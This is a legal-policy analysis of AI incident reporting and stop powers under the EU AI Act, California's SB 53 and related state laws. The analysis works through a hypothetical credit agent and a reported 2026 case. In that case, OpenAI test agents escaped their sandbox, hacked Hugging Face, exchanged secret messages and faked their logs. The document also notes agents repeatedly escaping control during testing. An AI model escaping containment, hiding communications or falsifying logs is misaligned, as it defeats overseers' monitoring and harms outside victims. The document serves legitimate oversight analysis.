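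Suspending the agent does not get loans for the women it has already refused, and neither Article 20 nor Article 26(5) requires anyone to reconsider their applications. The bank may be able to identify these women from its logs, and they may have claims under discrimination law.

If the bank leaves the agent running, it risks a fine. Standard Intelligence's guide to Article 26 puts the maximum for breaching that article at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, 3% would be €60 million. The authority would first have to show that the bank had reason to consider the agent a risk and kept it running, and the analyst's email would be its best evidence.

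### Whether deployers will stop in time

The main reason to rely on the deployer is speed. The bank can see its own approval rates and switch off its own agent that afternoon without affecting other customers. It needs only reason to consider that there may be a risk, whereas an authority using Article 79 must first evaluate the system and find a breach. An authority can also order a recall, which includes disabling a system, but that would be a slower way to stop one bank's agent. Perez acknowledges this power in a note, but slightly overstates the gap by arguing that the Act leaves the stopping of a running system to private companies because no public authority can operate the stop button or invoke the deployer's duty to suspend.

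An incident outside these rules shows how quickly a company close to the harm can react. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. But Hugging Face was defending itself, whereas a bank whose agent refuses creditworthy women loses only some business while the women bear most of the harm.

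Stopping the agent, by contrast, costs the bank money immediately. It needs loan officers to do the work, perhaps while still paying for the agent, and applicants who face a long wait may go elsewhere. It also has to report itself to an authority that may then investigate how it used the agent. If it waits for another week of data, the problem may turn out to be a statistical fluke. The fine is uncertain and comes later, so managers can easily persuade themselves that waiting is prudent. This temptation probably grows as the bank comes to rely on the agent and lets go of the staff who assessed loans.

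In 340 of the 972 incidents in Perez's data where nobody stopped the system, someone could have used an available stop. That is consistent with hesitation over cost, but the study did not establish why people failed to act. It also draws on a database of reported harms, which is likely to miss cases where a company quietly switched off a system in time.

People can fail to press a stop button even when they have nothing to lose by pressing it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Passengers went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he later died. Giving a named employee the authority to stop the agent, as Article 26(2) requires, may help with such inaction. It does less about the cost of a suspension, because Article 26 does not provide for compensating the bank. The bank could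 negotiate a contract that waives its fees during a suspension, and it could keep enough trained loan officers to manage without the agent for a few weeks.

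## Reporting a serious incident under the EU AI Act

Suspending the credit agent protects only the bank's own applicants. Other banks may be running the same update, and a market surveillance authority cannot act on a problem it does not know about. Article 73 of the AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Article 55 separately requires reporting by providers of models with systemic risk.

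Because the high-risk rules start only in December 2027, Article 55 is the only one of the two with any effect so far.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance, lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. An agent can therefore cause a serious incident without crashing, as when the credit agent turns down women while its software runs normally.

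Death and serious harm to health are the most obvious harms on the list. The word "indirectly" matters here because a person often acts on the system's output before anyone is harmed. Standard Intelligence's *Serious Incident Reporting*, a compliance guide, describes a system whose incorrect analysis leads a physician to a decision that harms the patient. The guide treats this as a serious incident because the system's output contributed to the harm, even though the physician made the final decision. That reading fits the Act's wording, but it is not an official interpretation.

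A disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible to be reportable on that ground. If an AI system blacks out a city for six hours before engineers restore power, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible. It would still have to report the incident if someone on a home ventilator died because of the blackout.

A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights does not have to be serious to count as a serious incident. Under a literal reading, one unlawful rejection by a hiring agent would be enough. Standard Intelligence's examples involve patterns, such as a recruitment system that discriminates against a significant number of applicants. The definition does not require a pattern, but authorities may prefer that narrower approach because they could otherwise receive a report for every unlawful rejection.

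Harm to property or the environment must be serious to be reportable. The Act does not specify how large a loss must be, or whether files that an AI agent deletes count as property.

Under Article 73, some providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. They include makers of AI medical devices, and providers of Annex III systems who have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. If a diagnostic device contributes to a patient's death, its manufacturer follows the medical device rules on reporting instead.

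### When the provider must report

The provider reports to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it must do so immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. An outer limit also applies, and it runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

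- 15 days in general, which is also California's usual limit under SB 53
- 10 days if a person has died
- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states

After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause. But the maximum time allowed for reporting a death is five times as long as for a disruption of infrastructure, perhaps because delay during a power grid failure can endanger many more people.

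Suppose the bank's analyst circulates the approval figures on Monday 6 March 2028, and the bank calls the software firm that day. The firm has until 21 March to report, but if it finds on 10 March that its update probably caused the refusals, it must report then. If the update is also causing women to be refused in several other countries, the refusals may be a widespread infringement, which must be reported by 8 March. The bank sees only its own applicants, so it cannot tell which deadline applies, and the firm would have to check its other customers within two days.

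A provider might try to delay the start of the period by claiming that it was not "aware" of a serious incident until it had found the causal link, since a serious incident is by definition one that the AI system led to. That argument would make the outer limit pointless, because the limit is for providers that are still looking for the link.

The limits also mention awareness by the deployer, "where applicable". The better reading is that the deployer's awareness counts only when the deployer has to report because it cannot reach the provider. Article 73 uses the same phrase in its rule on incomplete reports, where the phrase refers to whoever is submitting the report. Another possible reading is that the firm's 15 days start when the bank first notices the problem, even if the bank takes a week to call.

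A bank that builds a credit agent for its own use might have another way to avoid reporting, because Article 73 applies to high-risk systems "placed on the Union market" and the bank has put its agent into service without selling it to anyone. But a later paragraph of the article also mentions systems "put into service", which suggests that legislators meant to cover such systems.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus left Article 73 and the definition of a serious incident unchanged, but providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises now report serious incidents to that office, within the same time limits. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company with a representative in Ireland sells a hiring agent that discriminates against applicants in Spain, the AI Office must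 tell the Irish authority, but the new rule does not mention the Spanish one.

### Incomplete reports and spoiled evidence

A provider that has not finished investigating can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, which is sensible because early accounts are often wrong. Perez notes that the first account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. Five weeks later, investigators reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them had joined the attack. But Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, so a provider could leave the authority with only the incomplete one for months.

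After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission.

Engineers could easily break this rule when investigating an agent. To find out why the credit agent refuses women, they would naturally reword its instructions, run it again and see what changes, which destroys evidence if nobody has kept the old instructions. Leaving the agent running can also destroy evidence, because its memory may change with every application. The rule restricts investigations and does not mention emergency stops, so the firm can stop the agent at once. The firm would be wise to copy the instructions, memory and logs first, if that takes minutes rather than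 days.

The rule binds the provider of the system, who may not control the underlying model. If the model company, unaware of the incident, replaces the model a week later, the provider may be unable to reproduce the refusals.

The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, under Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers serious risks. The seven days seem to start even when the first report is incomplete, so the official may have to decide with little evidence. The authority does not have to issue an order every time. Further measures may be unnecessary if the software firm has already disabled the agent everywhere.

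The authority's seven-day limit is short by the standards of EU enforcement, and it also applies to the AI Office. But Article 73 sets no consequence for missing the limit, and the seven days start only when the authority receives the report, so its deadline can fall 22 days after the provider learned of the incident.

National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. When an incident involves a breach of fundamental rights obligations, they must inform the national bodies that protect those rights too. An equality body could therefore learn of the bank's refusals even if none of the women complained.

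### What the Commission's guidance adds

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, nearly two months late, and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. As of early October 2026, the Commission appears not to have published one. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives it more time, but providers now designing their logs and contracts have only a draft to work from.

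Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidance assumes a single system, a single occurrence and a simple line from cause to harm. They want explicit recognition that unexpected behaviour can arise when AI systems interact. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes.

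These examples show that interacting systems can do damage, but they are weak evidence against the guidance. Fuel pricing and share trading are not among the Act's high-risk areas, so better guidance would not have made either event reportable under Article 73. The article's example of falsified data spreading through networked AI systems that control a power grid is more relevant, because critical infrastructure is a high-risk area.

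The problem they describe could also affect the bank. Suppose its credit agent exchanges risk scores with another firm's fraud-checking agent, and each treats the other's high score as new evidence against the applicant. The two products might turn down creditworthy women when used together, even if each passed its own tests. The Act's wording can cover this, since a system may lead to harm "indirectly" and a reasonable likelihood of a link is enough. But each provider could wait for the other to report, which the guidance could prevent by stating that both must.

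Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about AI agents, their autonomous use of tools or changes in their behaviour while running. Providers have to work out for themselves whether an agent whose behaviour gradually changes has had one incident or many.

### The separate duty for models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and to report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no limit in days, but the voluntary Code of Practice does. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists the Code's deadlines, shown in the right-hand column below.

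| | Article 73 | Article 55 and the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Who receives the report | National authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
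| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harms | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | A complete report, with no deadline | Updates every 4 weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Deadline for the authority to act | 7 days | None in Article 55 |
| Position in October 2026 | No high-risk systems to report on yet | Article 55 binding; limits in days apply to signatories |

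Article 55 can cover agents that Article 73 leaves out. The hospital's purchasing agent is not high-risk, so its provider would not have to report a patient's death under Article 73 even after December 2027. But if the agent runs on a model with systemic risk, the model company may have to report the death, because the definition of a serious incident includes incidents with any AI system. The company can report the death only if it learns of it. It may see the agent's requests to the model, but it does not see what happens in the dialysis ward, and the Act does not require the hospital to tell it.

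The five-day limit covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither event is on the Act's own list of harms. A signatory has a deadline for reporting stolen weights, but a company that has not signed could argue that the theft was not a serious incident because it harmed nobody's health, rights or property. That would be unfortunate, because a thief who has the weights can run the model where no authority can order it stopped.

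Lawyers already disagree about which incidents the duty covers. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts whether the Act required the report that OpenAI filed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

The Act may not require a report. Breaking into a company's servers is not on its list of serious incidents unless it seriously harms property or breaches, for example, data protection obligations. The agents were also being tested, and the Act excludes testing done before a model or system goes on the market. But the Code expressly mentions cyberattacks, so a signatory would find it hard to justify not reporting the incident.

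OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent because Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the break-in. If a developer's test agents damaged only its own servers, the developer could decide it owed no report, and nobody outside could challenge that decision. Herbosch's warning matters more for such incidents than for those with a public victim.

The Hugging Face case also shows why it matters when a time limit starts. OpenAI needed four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, so a five-day limit would have left it about one day to report if counted from the intrusion, but all five if counted from that discovery.

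### Incidents that never reach an authority

Some damaging events fall outside the list of harms. An agent might leak a company's trade secrets, send thousands of false messages in a customer's name or ruin a small supplier by cancelling its contracts. Lawyers could try to present some of these as harm to property or breaches of data protection law, but a provider that wants to avoid reporting them could plausibly argue that they are neither.

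Article 73 also excludes near misses, because a serious incident must have led to harm. Suppose the credit agent only recommends decisions, and a loan officer overrules every unjustified refusal. No woman loses a loan, so there is probably no serious incident, although the agent has the same fault as one that refuses 50 women a day. The authority may still learn of the fault, because the bank must inform the authority once it has reason to think the agent may present a risk. But that notice does not start the authority's seven days under Article 73.

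Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these reports reveal faults before anyone dies. An equivalent duty for AI agents would need a narrow definition of a near miss, because agents make small mistakes constantly and an authority that received a report of every one would struggle to find the dangerous ones.

Incidents are hardest to report when no single company can see everything that happened. For example, an employer using a hiring agent sees a shortlist, but may not know that the agent passed its ranking to another company's agent, which dropped everyone with a career break. The provider may have logs of the exchange but not know who missed out on a job because of it, so neither company has enough information on its own to recognise a serious incident.

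An AI agent's own account of an incident is a poor substitute for logs. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that in the office vending machine trial, Claude proposed delivering products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. An employer that copied an agent's explanation into an incident report could unintentionally mislead the authority.

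### Telling the provider and the authority at the same time

Article 26 requires a deployer to tell the provider about a serious incident before it tells the authorities. Legislators could instead require it to tell both at the same time. The authority would then get the deployer's own account before the provider could play down the incident. It would also learn of the incident even if the provider were slow to answer or, for example, persuaded a bank using the system that the refusals were a statistical fluke.

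The gain in time could be small. A conscientious bank can already call the software firm and then the authority five minutes later, so the change would mainly affect deployers that read "first" as allowing them to wait for the provider's reply. Simultaneous reports might also be less useful. The bank knows that approvals for women have fallen, but only the firm can say whether an update caused it, and many apparent incidents will turn out to be a customer's mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments already struggle to supply the technical expertise needed to oversee agents. Sorting through unfiltered reports would take up more of that expertise.

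A short first notice could address much of this objection. The bank would name the system, the suspected harm and the date, send the same notice to both recipients, and leave the technical explanation to the provider. Article 73 already allows incomplete reports, so authorities will have to deal with them anyway. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities enforceable access to the evidence that a stop must be based on, which would help them check the provider's explanation.

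Faster reporting also helps only if someone has the technical means to stop the agent. Simultaneous reporting does not help when the victim is an outsider, as Hugging Face was, because the victim is not the deployer and may not know whose agent is attacking it.

Simultaneous reporting would require a change to Article 73 as well, because the authority's seven days to act run from the provider's report. Unless a deployer's notice also started that period, the authority would hear about the credit agent sooner but would not have to act sooner.

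## Reporting a critical safety incident in California and other US states

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires the company that trained a model to report critical safety incidents. If a Californian bank's credit agent refused creditworthy women, neither the bank nor the software firm that built the agent on someone else's model would have to report it under this law. Legislators wrote SB 53 for rarer and larger dangers, such as AI-assisted weapons, stolen models and loss of human control.

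### Which companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the term "foundation model" for a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the figure in the EU's working test for systemic risk. The total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later.

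A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. The law can therefore apply to a company before it releases anything, and the duty to report covers models it uses only internally. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, excludes most testing before release.

A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies under the law at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Large frontier developers have extra duties. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and comply with it. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

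SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. A start-up with a very expensive model and little revenue could therefore ignore the duty without risking a fine under this law.

### The four kinds of incident

Any of these events is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
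2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also involve a model that does at least one of the following:

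- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The 50-person threshold could exclude some very serious events. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a chemical weapon, and the attack kills or seriously injures 40 people. Nobody has stolen the model or lost control of it, so the developer may have nothing to report. On the more natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the disaster reaches the size in the definition. An official could still argue that the weapon might have killed hundreds, so a catastrophic risk did materialise and the 40 casualties are harm resulting from it.

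The first and third categories set a much lower threshold, since one person's bodily injury is enough and it need not be serious. Neither covers property damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an early guide to the law, includes loss of control that causes major property damage, but the enacted text does not. If an agent escaped and wiped a company's records, the third category would not cover the incident, however valuable the records were.

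Legislators narrowed these categories while negotiating the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. Only the fourth category can still apply before anyone is harmed.

A separate part of SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and it defines a critical safety incident more broadly. The definition there covers foundation models of any size, and it includes theft of weights that leads to property damage. It helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not extend the company's duty to report. An employee whose job involves managing the risk of such incidents can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the company must not retaliate. The state might therefore hear from an employee about a danger that the company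 has no duty to report.

### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later. Unlike the EU's Article 73, SB 53 does not require the developer to investigate the incident. It also has no rule about preserving evidence.

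Because the 15 days run from discovery, a developer with poor monitoring has longer to report an incident. If the developer takes a month to notice that an escaped agent has injured someone, its report can arrive six weeks after the injury.

If the developer finds that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The law is unclear on whether the developer must still send the 15-day report to the Office of Emergency Services. A cautious developer would do both, because the Office might not otherwise learn of the incident.

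The 24-hour rule also has a gap, because it applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, and three of the four categories require actual harm. If an agent got into a hospital's network and was about to switch off the ventilators, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone until a patient was injured, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. Most developers would surely call the hospital anyway, but a rule for imminent danger ought to apply before anyone is hurt.

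Members of the public can also report incidents. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page run by the California Office of Emergency Services, links to a portal where they and developers can file reports confidentially. This is useful when the victim is an outsider, such as Hugging Face. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

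The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, but it could also keep another laboratory running a similar test from learning of the danger in time to change its precautions.

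From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because the law covers so few companies, almost any detailed description of an incident could identify the developer, so the Office may not be able to make the report both useful and anonymous.

The Office can also designate federal incident reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to follow those rules counts as complying with SB 53, even if the rules do not require it to send anything to California.

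If a large frontier developer fails to report, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly committee. For any company that counts as large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The risk of bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to report than the penalty.

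### A test agent breaks into another company's servers

Suppose a developer is testing how well its frontier agent can hack. The agent gets out of the closed test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. No one is hurt, and the clean-up costs $3 million.

The first category does not apply because it concerns a frontier model's weights. Even if the files contained another developer's weights, the theft would not be reportable on this ground until it caused death or injury.

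The second category comes closer, since an unsupervised cyberattack is listed conduct and the agent also evaded its developer's control. But $3 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. Property includes intangible property, so the value of destroyed data could count towards the total, but a fall in the victim's share price could not.

The third category requires a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define loss of control, and an official could argue that this incident was one because the developer did not intend the agent to leave the test environment. The incident still falls outside the category because no one was killed or injured.

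The fourth category depends on whether the agent deceived its own developer. Logging in with a stolen password deceives the victim, which is not enough. If the agent escaped through a software flaw and left accurate logs of what it did, the incident fits none of the four categories and the developer does not have to report it. If the agent falsified its logs to keep the developer from noticing, the fourth category might apply.

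This is close to what happened when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is because reportable incidents must kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

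That explanation does not rule out the fourth category, which requires no injury. The exclusion is also narrower than KQED suggests, because it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had not told them to leave the test environment. A test of hacking skill is not obviously a test of whether a model will deceive the people monitoring it. OpenAI could reply that hacking includes subverting controls, so a hacking test is bound to elicit that behavior.

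There is some evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had given his opinion. An official relying on them would still have to show that the agents faked the logs to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, and that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law does not specify how large an increase is material, or what baseline to measure it from.

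The argument that the fourth category required a report is therefore reasonable but far from certain. A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is correct, but it does not address the faked logs. If OpenAI discovered the faking only during its later investigation, it could also argue that the 15 days began with that discovery, not on the day it learned of the break-in.

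There seems to be no public count of the reports developers filed in 2026. The reports are confidential, and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies could have filed no reports and still complied, because the law may not have required one even for an incident as prominent as the Hugging Face break-in.

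International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a complaint that California's attorney general filed in November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and the figure does not show how many of the incidents, if any, SB 53 required OpenAI to report.

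### Whether California can halt a model

SB 53 gives no official the power to order a developer to suspend, restrict or withdraw a model. If the Office of Emergency Services received a report that an AI agent was attacking hospitals, the law would let it review the report and pass it to other agencies. The omission looks deliberate, because the same law expressly allows courts to issue injunctions protecting whistleblowers from retaliation.

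An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but even that requirement would not in itself have let an official order a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 left the requirement out. The Future of Privacy Forum says critics considered the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

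SB 53 has no direct duty to stop, but it comes closest by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework says it will pause a model after a certain kind of incident and the company carries on, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But a company can avoid this liability by promising less. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already claimed that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

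The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction under older laws, because SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place. Attorney General Rob Bonta did so on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

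Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says that Bonta's suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. The suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A court that accepted the nuisance claim might in principle order OpenAI to stop running a particular model until it could do so safely, but that would be more drastic than the remedies reported.

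OpenAI disputes the basis of the suit. A spokesperson says the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it does not rebut the allegation that the testing was unsafe. When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on whether unsafe testing of an AI model can be a public nuisance.

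The attorney general might also be able to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53 itself, since failing to report could be an unlawful business practice. But a court order to obey SB 53 would usually require the developer only to report or publish something. The model could keep running unless the developer had committed in its framework to stop it.

The attorney general can act more quickly by sending a letter. In January 2026, Bonta opened an investigation into sexual images that people had made with xAI's model Grok. That same week, he demanded that the company take immediate action to stop the creation and distribution of such images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The letter concerned certain illegal outputs and did not demand Grok's withdrawal. If a company ignores such a letter, the attorney general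 still has to persuade a court to intervene.

It is unclear whether two newer laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, both from September 2026, add a power to order AI systems suspended. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes two recently signed bills, which it does not name, as "designed to strengthen AI system safeguards", but a law can strengthen safeguards without giving an official that power. CBS also reports that Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, which concerns the technical means of stopping them. Bonta relied on older laws in November, but this is weak evidence about the new ones because California statutes normally take effect in the January after the governor signs them.

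### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it grew out of the vetoed SB 1047. The table compares the three, using the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 and the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the differences.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
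|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it covers | Models that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers that spend over $100 million on computing power |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Rule on stopping or holding back a model | Developer must be able to shut it down | None, apart from the developer's own framework | No deployment if the model poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" |
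| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |

New York's governor could negotiate substantial changes before signing, so the last column may not match the law that takes effect in January. Developers will need to check the final deadline and penalties.

As passed in 2025, the RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 in one important respect, since it prohibited companies from deploying certain dangerous models. But that prohibition does little about an agent that escapes during internal testing, as OpenAI's did. The bill also defined critical harm more narrowly. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in it, whereas SB 53 has neither condition. The bill's shorter reporting deadline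 would be of little use for incidents outside this definition.

Illinois has followed California as well, with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as the inspiration for similar frameworks in both states. The shared approach lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices and gives government bodies a way to check their claims. Illinois may not use California's deadline or its four categories, or give its officials the same powers, so a developer could not assume that a report written for California would also satisfy Illinois.

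### Knowledge without the power to act

Supporters of SB 53 argue that legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. Ziosi writes that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. Reports and published frameworks address this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Brookings similarly argues that California can collect this evidence without freezing a valuable technology. The cost to companies should be low because, as Brookings notes, much of the law codifies what the major developers already claim to do.

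Critics reply that the state may learn of a danger and be unable to act on it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group whose affiliate sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and obliged companies to take further measures against loss of control. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He was running for Congress when he said so and has an interest in being proved right, but SB 1047's shutdown requirement is relevant to the problem.

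The critics' argument is strongest when an agent is still causing harm. A report due in 15 days cannot help much with an attack that lasts a weekend, and even a report made within 24 hours goes to the Office, which cannot order a stop. The report can still be useful, because the Office can pass it to the attorney general, who can seek an injunction, or to a federal agency that may be able to act.

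The Hugging Face case reveals a different problem, because the state interprets SB 53 as not having required OpenAI to tell it anything. This also undermines the supporters' argument, since a law meant to build knowledge will not build much if it leaves out nearly every incident in which luck prevented harm. Ziosi acknowledges that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

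*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". One modest amendment would add a fifth category of critical safety incident for any frontier model that gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would then have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 15 days of tracing it to its own agents, but California would still have needed a court order to make the company pause its tests.

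## How a national authority in the EU orders a system withdrawn or recalled

National market surveillance authorities in the EU can order a company to take an AI system off the market, a power that SB 53 does not give California's officials. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets each member state decide whether its authority uses its powers directly, through another public body or with a court's approval, so the same order may take longer in one country than in another.

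Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, authorities can act on few breaches of the AI Act. The most serious are the practices prohibited by Article 5, which since 2 December 2026 have included AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. That ban followed an outcry after users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, with xAI's Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*.

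### A photo editor that undresses people

Suppose a small Belgian firm sells an online photo editor built on another company's image model. On 7 December 2026, a Danish school tells Denmark's market surveillance authority that pupils have used the editor to make nude images of classmates. TechCentral describes national authorities as the primary enforcers of the ban. The AI Office would be responsible for the firm if the firm or its corporate group had also made the model.

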